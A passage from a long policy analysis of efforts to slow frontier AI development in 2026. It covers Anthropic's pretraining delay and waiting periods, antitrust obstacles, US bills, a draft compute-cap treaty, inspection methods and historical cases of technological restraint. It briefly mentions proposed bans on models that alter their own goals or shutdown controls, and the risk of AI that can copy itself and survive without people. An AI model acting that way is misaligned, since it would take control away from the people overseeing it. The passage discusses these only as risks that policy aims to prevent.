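| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About two months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait applied to every small improvement in a model. The group also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

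Amodei and Lifland seem to disagree because they are measuring different things. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" compared with the gap between American companies, which is rarely more than a few months. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be about half its lead. Lifland is asking when AI anywhere becomes dangerous. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the model it starts training in January may be better than the one it would have started in November. Its rivals' work continues too. A delay can therefore use up much of one company's lead while making very little difference to when AI becomes dangerous.

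In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down could add a year or two before AI reached critical levels. Lifland estimates that even the 60- to 90-day wait would add less than half a year, and Anthropic's 14-day version about a month. Nearly all the remaining time would have to come from thresholds and the power to block, which are the hardest parts of the plan to define.

### Whether it is enough

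Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first read the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 would be closer. He calculates that if the point of no return is six generations of models away, 14-day waits would delay it by only 84 days. He is deliberately generous in assuming no progress during the waits. If each generation only doubled the speed of research, the formula above would give a delay of 42 days.

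He also thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that others will follow, because in his view anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. He belongs to a camp that wants companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against this position in November. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was among those who defended it in reply.

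A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put the main argument for continuing in numbers. If the chance that things go well is 80% when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and 60% when a rival does, stopping alone looks like a mistake. This assumes the rivals' 60% is fixed, but supporters of SURA expect a dramatic halt to change how rivals and governments behave. If Anthropic had an even chance of building it first, continuing would give a 70% chance of a good outcome, so stopping would be better if it raised the rivals' figure by more than ten percentage points. Nobody knows how large that effect would be, since no leading company has tried stopping. The argument also relies on Anthropic's judgment that it is safer than its rivals, who may believe the same about themselves.

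Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions Amodei's strategy of starting a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition spreads them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to copy them does not justify making everyone go faster.

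The recruiting story plausibly explains how practices that require little sacrifice spread, but it is less useful for explaining how more demanding ones would. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because of competition. A race to the top would have to overcome the same pressure for a 60-day wait to spread without a law.

Lifland thinks the main disagreement is about how long safety research needs. He expects reducing the risk to a very low level to take many years, far longer than any American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and partly because of AI's benefits. His plan would at least allow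 about enough time if safety research needs another year or two, but no domestic waiting period would be nearly long enough if it needs ten.

Some people doubted that the pretraining delay was a real sacrifice. Another commenter on the same post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and have other uses for its computers. Others answered that moving staff was a real sacrifice, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic said the delay helped it move people to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is better evidence than a promise, though the total does not show how many problems were serious. Lotz reports that Amodei is prepared to extend the delay if it is too short.

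### Whether it is needed, and whom it serves

People who think AI will spread slowly and remain under human control see little reason to pace it. Amodei's essays do not refute this view, since fast progress is not itself a harm. But the acceleration makes it harder to assume, as they do, that institutions will have decades to adapt. A waiting period might still appeal to a sceptic who thinks a catastrophe unlikely, because it has little downside until AI is doing most of the research.

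Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He invited suspicion in September by writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slowed every developer equally could keep the current leaders ahead.

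Most details of Amodei's proposals do not favor Anthropic. A wait before using the best model for research would slow the company with that model more than a competitor catching up with published methods. The law would apply only near the frontier, so it would not burden small companies. Amodei also opposes using a federal bill to stop states from passing stricter laws in most areas, and wants AI companies to remain liable for negligent harm even when they comply with the new rules. A company interested only in protecting itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. However, his support for tighter controls on chip exports to China does serve Anthropic's commercial interests, whatever its other merits.

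Huang's dissent deserves the same scrutiny, since Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would need fewer of them if they slowed down. A financial interest on either side is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% after the announcement, to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November. The company had gone public earlier that month at $83 a share, and the price had since dipped below that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, contrasted the rise with mounting criticism of the company from the AI safety community. One morning's trading is little evidence of why the price rose, but it weakens the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a delay. They may also have thought this one was too short to matter.

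### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

The obvious way for AI companies to slow their race is to agree on a pace, but American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hold back new products can break that law even if the companies never discuss prices.

An awkward precedent dates from 1969, when the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. That delay harmed the public, whereas AI companies would say that theirs protected it. The courts have been reluctant to accept that defence. A professional association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme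 Court ruled that the association could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

This is probably what Amodei had in mind when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". The law leaves companies several other routes:

- Each company may slow down by its own decision, and may copy a rival's announced policy as long as they have not agreed on it.
- Companies may jointly ask the government to regulate them, as their employees did in July.
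- They can often agree on common methods of testing, which restrict competition much less than an agreed limit on training would.
- Congress can require a pace by law or exempt a particular agreement. The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, already gives companies some protection when they make voluntary agreements under government supervision.

The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. That would reduce the risk of a government challenge, but would not stop a customer or competitor from suing.

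Competition law therefore explains why Amodei's second step needs the government, but not why Anthropic chose to wait 14 days when he had recommended at least 60. Anthropic could have adopted the longer wait alone without breaking competition law. It chose the shorter one because it was racing its competitors, and only a rule binding them would change that.

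## Legal moratoria, caps on computing power and agreements between states

A national law could hold every developer in one country to the same pace, and an agreement between governments could extend that limit abroad. Members of the US Congress proposed several such laws in 2026, but none had passed by early December. Researchers outside government have drafted treaties that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

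### Bills before the US Congress

| Bill | Stage | What it would stop or slow | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | Introduced in the Senate in March 2026 and the House in June | Building and upgrading AI data centres | When Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Superintelligence, permanently, and the most advanced AI, temporarily | The temporary pause ends when a new department has safety rules in place |
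| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced in September 2026 | AI that improves itself | When federal safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Growth in capabilities, or in the inputs to development | When the regulator decides |

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, and LegiScan's 2026 record lists 15 sponsors of the House version, all Democrats. The Senate text covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. Work could resume only once new laws provided for federal review of AI products before release, shared AI's economic gains with workers, protected households from higher electricity bills and let communities reject a site. Few of these conditions concern how capable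 AI is, so the moratorium could end while AI was advancing dangerously fast, or continue because of a dispute about union jobs.

This bill would freeze hardware but not restrict algorithms. At the growth rates used earlier for the 2023 pause (fourfold a year for compute, threefold for algorithms), American developers' effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of twelvefold. They would need about two years and three months to make an advance that now takes one year. They could reduce the effect by moving existing computers from serving customers to training. Building abroad would be harder, because the bill also bans exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

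*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Matching people is a far lower bar than the one in the preamble to the 2025 statement, which defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms people at essentially everything. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

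Critics also say that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the text bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but that doesn't settle which existing models would be legal. Casar has since suggested a "skinny" bill limited to recursive self-improvement, which would still have to define that term, as the current text does not.

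Representative Ro Khanna's plan is closer to the narrow version. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the plan would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until an agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training of frontier models and regulate the chips they run on.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four aimed directly at pace. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, quote a clause that would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The center could instead limit inputs such as compute. The draft has sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though emergency orders to halt a dangerous model would be available almost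 immediately. METR's time horizon, which doubles about every 110 days, would grow roughly thirtyfold in those 18 months.

Other bipartisan bills would give officials information or emergency controls without setting the pace of AI development. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Congressman George Whitesides, describes one that would monitor how well AI systems do AI research on their own. Another, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, would require large developers to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

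### Why compute is the usual lever

Regulators can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the speed each achieves in practice and by the running time, whereas they cannot easily measure intelligence. The chips come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. China makes its own AI chips, but fewer and less advanced ones. Governments could therefore monitor a handful of factories, much as the Montreal Protocol's members controlled a few chemical producers.

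A large cluster is also hard to hide, though this depends heavily on where the cap is set. The table assumes Nvidia H100 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Real training runs usually achieve less, so they might take two or three times longer than the table shows.

| Cluster | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years |
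| 1,000 chips | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years |
| 14,000 chips | 20 megawatts | 20 hours | 12 weeks |
| 100,000 chips | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days |

A developer that wants to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a few months needs a site that draws as much power as a small town. Satellites can spot its cooling equipment, and the electricity company will know about it. But a thousand chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a couple of weeks, would fit in an ordinary industrial building. A strict cap therefore needs much more intrusive inspection than a loose one.

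### A draft treaty in detail

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The fullest version of the idea so far is the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Their main terms are:

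- *Training.* Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must declare runs above 10²² FLOP and let inspectors monitor them.
- *Existing models.* Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to modify a model that predates the agreement. People can keep using models they have already downloaded.
- *Chips.* Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost roughly half a million dollars, must move them to registered sites. Monitors at chip factories count new production.
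- *Inspection.* Inspectors check what the chips at registered sites are doing. Members also share intelligence and can demand inspections of places they suspect.
- *Research.* Members ban work on more efficient training methods, and on methods for training across scattered or ordinary computers. Inspectors interview researchers, and the agreement protects whistleblowers.
- *Enforcement.* Members begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort they may sabotage or destroy computers, including those of a country that has not joined.
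- *Ending.* There is no fixed end date, and the executive council decides when to relax the limits. A country that wants to leave must give notice and help the others confirm that it will not build what the agreement forbids.

The 16-chip registration limit is based on how long training would take. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Someone who kept a cluster just below the registration limit would need about two years to reach the cap on training.

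Scher and colleagues set that cap slightly below the computing power needed to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would allow existing products to stay in use, but new ones would have to be smaller.

### How a fixed cap erodes

If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a fixed cap *C* allows work that would have needed *C* × *gᵗ* computing power at the start. Threefold annual growth is a common estimate, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses it as an example of normal progress. At that rate, more efficient algorithms closed the gap between the draft treaty's cap and DeepSeek-V3 within a year, in August 2026, before any government had agreed to the cap.

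| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10²⁴ cap allows after two years | After four years | Cap needed after four years to stay equally strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 9 times | 8 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |

The last row shows the effect if algorithms make two years' worth of threefold annual gains in a single year. There is some evidence that this could happen. Reason reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with research. That rate also reflects growth in compute, so it does not prove that algorithmic progress alone has doubled in speed.

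METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss points to an even sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity, a measure of error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration.

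Putting this sevenfold figure into the table would be a mistake. Suppose effective compute had grown threefold a year before the break, and each tripling always reduced the error by the same amount. The new rate would then imply growth of about 2,400 times a year, which is hardly believable as a lasting trend. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. In that case, much of the acceleration is catching up and should fade.

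Broader measures of capability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Many capability tests let a model reason at length, which perplexity does not measure. The threefold rate is therefore still a reasonable central case, but the treaty's drafters should also plan for the possibility of a ninefold rate.

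Even in the central case, a cap that offset improvements in algorithms would have to fall to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen chips can perform that much computation in a week, so inspectors would have to police small university laboratories. The draft also restricts research because the alternative to lowering the cap is to slow algorithmic progress. The cap itself would slow progress somewhat, because researchers can test certain improvements only in large training runs that it would forbid. If the two effects together held gains to 1.5 times a year, the cap could stay at a workable level for much longer.

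A limit on results would avoid this erosion. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses OpenAI's suggestion that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss, so a developer could not use it to get around the limit. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could improve its product a great deal at that stage without changing the loss. Companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, since each now measures loss on its own data.

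### How inspectors could check

| Task | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Find large undeclared sites | Satellite images, electricity records, intelligence | Usable now for sites of tens of megawatts, unreliable for small ones |
| Count chips | Factory records, serial numbers, counts on site | Familiar from arms control, but chips already sold are hard to trace |
| Confirm a chip's location | Timing its replies to servers in known places | Prototypes, untested against a determined government |
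| Check what chips are computing | Rerunning samples of recorded work | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Detect banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident inspectors | Weak, because a few people can work in private |

Chips already in circulation would leave a serious gap in a new chip registry. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied in December that he had known the company's chips were being diverted to China through a customer, Megaspeed. Huang had earlier told Bloomberg that Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped to that customer. If even the seller cannot be sure where its chips went, a registry would miss some of them. It would become more complete over time, because chips wear out and monitors could count the replacements as they left the factory.

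Telling permitted work from forbidden work is harder than counting chips. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for a program to score, which looks a lot like serving customers from outside. The 10²³ limit on modifying existing models is therefore harder to check than the limit on training new ones. Inspectors can easily verify that a chip is switched off, so a complete halt would be simpler to police than a partial one, though much more expensive.

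Inspection also exposes trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's staff had seen that evidence, though, and could publish their main conclusions. International inspectors might work the same way, reporting only whether a site complied. But an American company would be revealing its methods to inspectors a rival government had helped choose. Much of the evidence METR saw was also open to several interpretations.

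States can take many years to agree on how to verify an arms control treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They argued about how to measure the explosions until 1990, when the treaty came into force, though both had said they would respect the limit in the meantime. An AI agreement could also begin before its verification was complete, but a model trained in secret might do much more damage than one oversized test.

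### Rivalry, open models and secret projects

A government that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to comply with an agreement. American companies make a similar argument against domestic limits. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues had first imagined beginning with an international deal, but later proposed starting at home. That might preserve a lead for a while, but it does nothing to assure China that the United States will keep its word.

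China has its own reason to distrust limits on computing power, because a cap would let the country with the best existing models keep them while stopping the other from catching up. US export controls, which Amodei wants to keep during any talks with China, add to that distrust. Both governments could still prefer keeping the gap fixed to a race that neither expects to control, but only if they feared losing control of AI more than losing to each other. An agreement might also need to offer China something in return, such as access to chips at inspected sites.

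Nobody can recall open-weight models, whose developers have published the files needed to run them. Scher and colleagues accept this and try only to prevent large modifications. Their rule would stop a company from using a great deal of compute to turn an old model into a much stronger one, but efficiency gains weaken this limit just as they weaken the cap on training. Each year without an agreement also adds more capable models that people can keep, so an agreement signed in 2027 would start from a higher level of danger than one signed when the draft appeared.

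Critics worry most about secret projects. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* argues that a global ban would be unenforceable from the start because AI hardware is far easier to distribute or conceal than the materials for nuclear weapons. This is true of small clusters but much less true of the sites needed to reach the frontier. The essay also concedes that treaties can slow the spread of a technology, which is all that pacing requires. A hidden project would also have to recruit specialists, obtain unregistered chips and keep everyone quiet for months.

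Open defection may be the greater danger. A government that expelled the inspectors and seized 100,000 registered H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks at the speed assumed above, or in about a month at a more realistic one. Nuclear inspectors call this interval the breakout time. Sanctions would be too slow, which helps explain why the draft allows members to destroy hardware. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by spreading the chips across several countries or limiting the connections between chips.

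### Who would hold the power

An agreement strict enough to work would give a few officials enormous authority. The draft's council could decide which training runs were legal worldwide, and a member state could bomb a data centre in a country that had never agreed to the rules. Governments might also exempt their own military projects, so the people with the most weapons would also control the most capable AI.

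Supporters can reply that a few companies already make these decisions and that voters cannot remove their executives, but a company cannusually not order an air strike. More members on the council, independent judges and published evidence would reduce the danger of abuse but slow decisions down, which is a serious drawback when breakout times are short. The authority to use force is the draft's weakest point, since an attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Against such a country, members would probably have to rely on making cheating slow and visible.

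### Official positions in late 2026

President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call reports that he also called superintelligence a race that the United States was winning and would keep winning. He has signed only a voluntary accord with American companies. That week Sanders urged him to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence, and Khanna called for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

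China has been more willing than the United States to propose international institutions. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and offered to host a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan includes support for shared safety standards and wider access to AI, but no limits on training. The two governments have made at least one narrow commitment. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is easier to make than a compute cap because neither side has to give up anything it wants to build.

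The planned hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, is similarly modest. It will help only if the two governments trust each other enough to admit accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but they had been negotiating the ban since 1958.

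## What the cases share and where AI differs

A treaty limiting AI would need rival governments to agree. Of the technologies that people slowed or stopped in the earlier cases, only CFCs needed such an agreement. The table compares all eight cases on this and other points. The Office of Technology Assessment never stopped a technology, so the first row describes the supersonic airliner, the subject of one of the disputes that led to the office.

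| Case | What people knew when they tried to control it | Who had to stop | Who paid | Commercial stakes | Substitutes | Could the harm be reversed? | Did the pace change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner, 1963–71 | Years of data on noise, disputed claims about ozone | One programme | Mostly the government | Contracts, but no passengers | Ordinary jets | Noise yes, ozone loss slowly | Yes, Congress ended the programme |
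| Biology pauses, 1974 and 2014 | Very little | A small research community | Mostly public funders | Low at first | Safer experiments | Perhaps not, if an organism spread | Yes, for selected experiments |
| SPICE balloon, 2011–12 | The test was harmless but its purpose contentious | One team | A research council | One patent application | Computer models, laboratory work | Yes, for the test | Test cancelled, wider research continued |
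| Leaded petrol and CFCs | Lead was a known poison, and chemists had explained the threat to ozone | A few producers, many users | Private firms | Very high | Available, some at higher cost | Lead damage no, ozone over decades | Yes, but decades late for lead |
| Pause letter and superintelligence statement, 2023 and 2025 | Mostly predictions | A few developers | Private investors | High | Existing models | Unknown | No |
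| Company thresholds, 2023–26 | Ambiguous test results | Each company separately | Private investors | Very high | Added safeguards | Unknown | Some releases delayed |
| Pacing campaign, 2026 | Measured acceleration, some incidents | A few developers | Private investors | Very high | Older models | Unknown | Slightly, at one company |
| Legal caps and treaties | The same | Many firms, at least two governments | Investors and governments | Very high, also military | Models below the cap | Unknown | No, none is in force |

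Knowledge explains the last column poorly. Biologists stopped experiments whose dangers they could only guess at, while the US government kept funding an airliner after its own tests had shown how much people disliked sonic booms. Control explains more, because Congress, the research council and the biologists could each stop the work by withholding money or labour they already controlled. Their demands were also narrow, so most of the people affected had other work to do. CFC producers had other products to sell, and each knew that its competitors would face the same limits under the treaty.

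Several cases don't fit. In 1925 leaded petrol had few makers, workable alternatives and hardly any engines that depended on it, and lead was known to be poisonous. Control still failed, because the government accepted a short study and left later research to the industry. The 2023 pause letter also failed, though it concerned only a handful of developers, so having few actors is not enough to make control work. Conversely, CFC spray cans had millions of buyers and no public funder, yet Americans began to give them up before anyone had observed ozone loss.

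None of the four historical cases involved pacing in the strict sense of setting how fast a technology's capabilities may advance. People ended a programme, postponed particular experiments or phased out a product. The staged limits on lead and CFCs come closest, but they set how fast use would fall. These cases are therefore better precedents for stopping something specific than for holding a whole field to a chosen speed.

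### Wider surveys of restraint

Eight cases are too few to separate six possible causes, so it helps to look at larger collections. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated three technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to use but that people avoided or slowed. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the results:

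- *Geoengineering* might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
- *Nuclear power* became about ten times as expensive to build in the United States because of safety regulation, and Italy banned it.
- *Human challenge trials*, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

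These cases support the finding that a small scientific community can hold back its own field. They also show that such a community can change its mind quickly. In 2006 the ozone chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the Earth with particles, and within two years the annual number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

In nuclear power and challenge trials, officials who approve something harmful get the blame, but hardly anyone blames them for refusing something useful, so they lean towards refusal. This incentive is mostly absent from the eight cases. A government agency with the power to block AI models might behave the same way. It would then slow development more than its formal criteria suggest, and be more likely to hold back useful models.

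Korzekwa admits to writing more confidently than the evidence allows, and the main doubt is who would have gained from going ahead. Cheaper electricity and earlier vaccines benefit everyone a little, so no company had to turn down most of that value. AI companies, however, expect to collect a large part of AI's value. The three cases are therefore weaker evidence about resisting temptation than the trillions of dollars involved suggest.

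Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) draws on a much longer list, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas later put the total at about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigation. The reasons range from treaties and fear of accidents to cost and bureaucratic infighting, and some are disputable. For example, the essay attributes the early decline of electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation.

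Maas finds that countries and companies more often held back on their own when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution owned it, or when the public disliked it. The supersonic airliner met all three conditions by 1971. The public dislikes AI to some extent, but several companies own it, and nearly every intermediate model is a product. The last difference is probably the most important one between AI and the technologies that people abandoned.

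Both collections suffer from selection bias. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases of restraint, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds or what causes it. For example, if nine in ten abandoned technologies had a single owner, that would not explain why they were abandoned if nine in ten technologies that went ahead had one too. The criteria are also loose. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven further types of case that the group has not investigated, including CFCs, airships and dietary restrictions.

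Maas points to a bias that works the other way. People forget weapons that states planned but never built, or assume afterwards that they could never have worked. Restraint may therefore be more common than it looks. The two biases do not cancel out, because undercounting affects estimates of how often people hold back, while collecting only successes makes it hard to tell why they do.

A better sample would start with serious proposals for restraint and include the failures, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work on that period, when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. It concludes that a powerful new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most still fail. The eight cases here are a biased sample because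 the historical ones are well known partly for having changed something, while the AI ones are recent and unfinished.

### How entrenched AI has become

Anthropic's stock-market filings give an unusually exact measure of one kind of entrenchment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company has promised that sum in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total depended on contractual conditions or came with a right to terminate. The company cannot easily get out of the remaining $680 billion or so, about three quarters of that total.

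Other measures show how far AI has spread, though they are older:

- *Economic growth.* The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for about 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. This figure overstates AI's contribution, because Americans import much of the equipment and use some of it for other things.
- *Users.* OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.
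- *Open-weight models.* Airbnb's chief executive said the same month that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, for customer service.

These figures measure size, not how hard it is to give something up. A car built for leaded petrol needed lead, whereas a company can often replace one AI model with another in a few weeks. Most users also depend on the models they have now and would lose nothing immediately if the next one came a year late. But many investors paid for data centres on the assumption that AI would keep improving. A slowdown in capability would therefore meet resistance mainly from AI companies and the people who finance them, while a ban on existing models would also anger hundreds of millions of users.

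The commitments complicate even a slowdown. Anthropic could use its computers to serve customers instead of training new models, and keep earning money to pay for the computers. But if customers moved to a rival with a better model, Anthropic would still owe the $70.7 billion.

### Where a few people still have control

In Collingridge's terms, AI looks like a late technology, but the supply of its most important inputs still looks like that of an early one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists conditions that could still help governments restrain AI. Chip production is still concentrated, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. So few researchers can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that most frontier development is in the United States,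 so a short US pause could cover much of it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* put AI among the weakly defined technologies in Parson's framework. That still describes the use of AI, but training a frontier model is closer to running a nuclear power station, because it takes a huge facility, a competent operator and specialised equipment. The politics differ, since hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules for reactors, while several AI companies and the US administration oppose binding limits on AI.

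Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and asks what could take these controls away. The paper identifies 15 ways and judges how hard each would be to undo:

| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms, new methods of building AI, training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, releasing AI that can survive and copy itself without people |
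| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips, losing track of new chip production, training across scattered computers, failed limits on research, society's dependence on AI, a less favourable balance of power between states |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors, AI companies' political influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

Only the middle row covers society's dependence, which is what Collingridge meant by entrenchment. The worst entries concern knowledge and copies. Nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. A developer could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to another government that no copy remained. AI companies have no equivalent to closing a CFC plant in front of inspectors, as chemical producers could.

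More efficient algorithms also weaken the control that large facilities provide. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only 16 in about eight years at the lower rate, or about two years at the higher. These estimates come from different methods and may not hold for long, but they lead to very different deadlines for a policy that relies on finding large data centres.

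Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, that argument would justify almost any restriction at any time. It is more persuasive for the measures the paper recommends, such as tracking chips, developing monitoring equipment and requiring companies to report capabilities, because these impose a small burden compared with a halt and keep a halt possible.

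### Whether understanding grows with maturity

Collingridge assumed that people understand a technology better as it matures, and that waiting therefore produces evidence. The same assumption underlies the "evidence dilemma" in *The International AI Safety Report 2026*, as described in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026).

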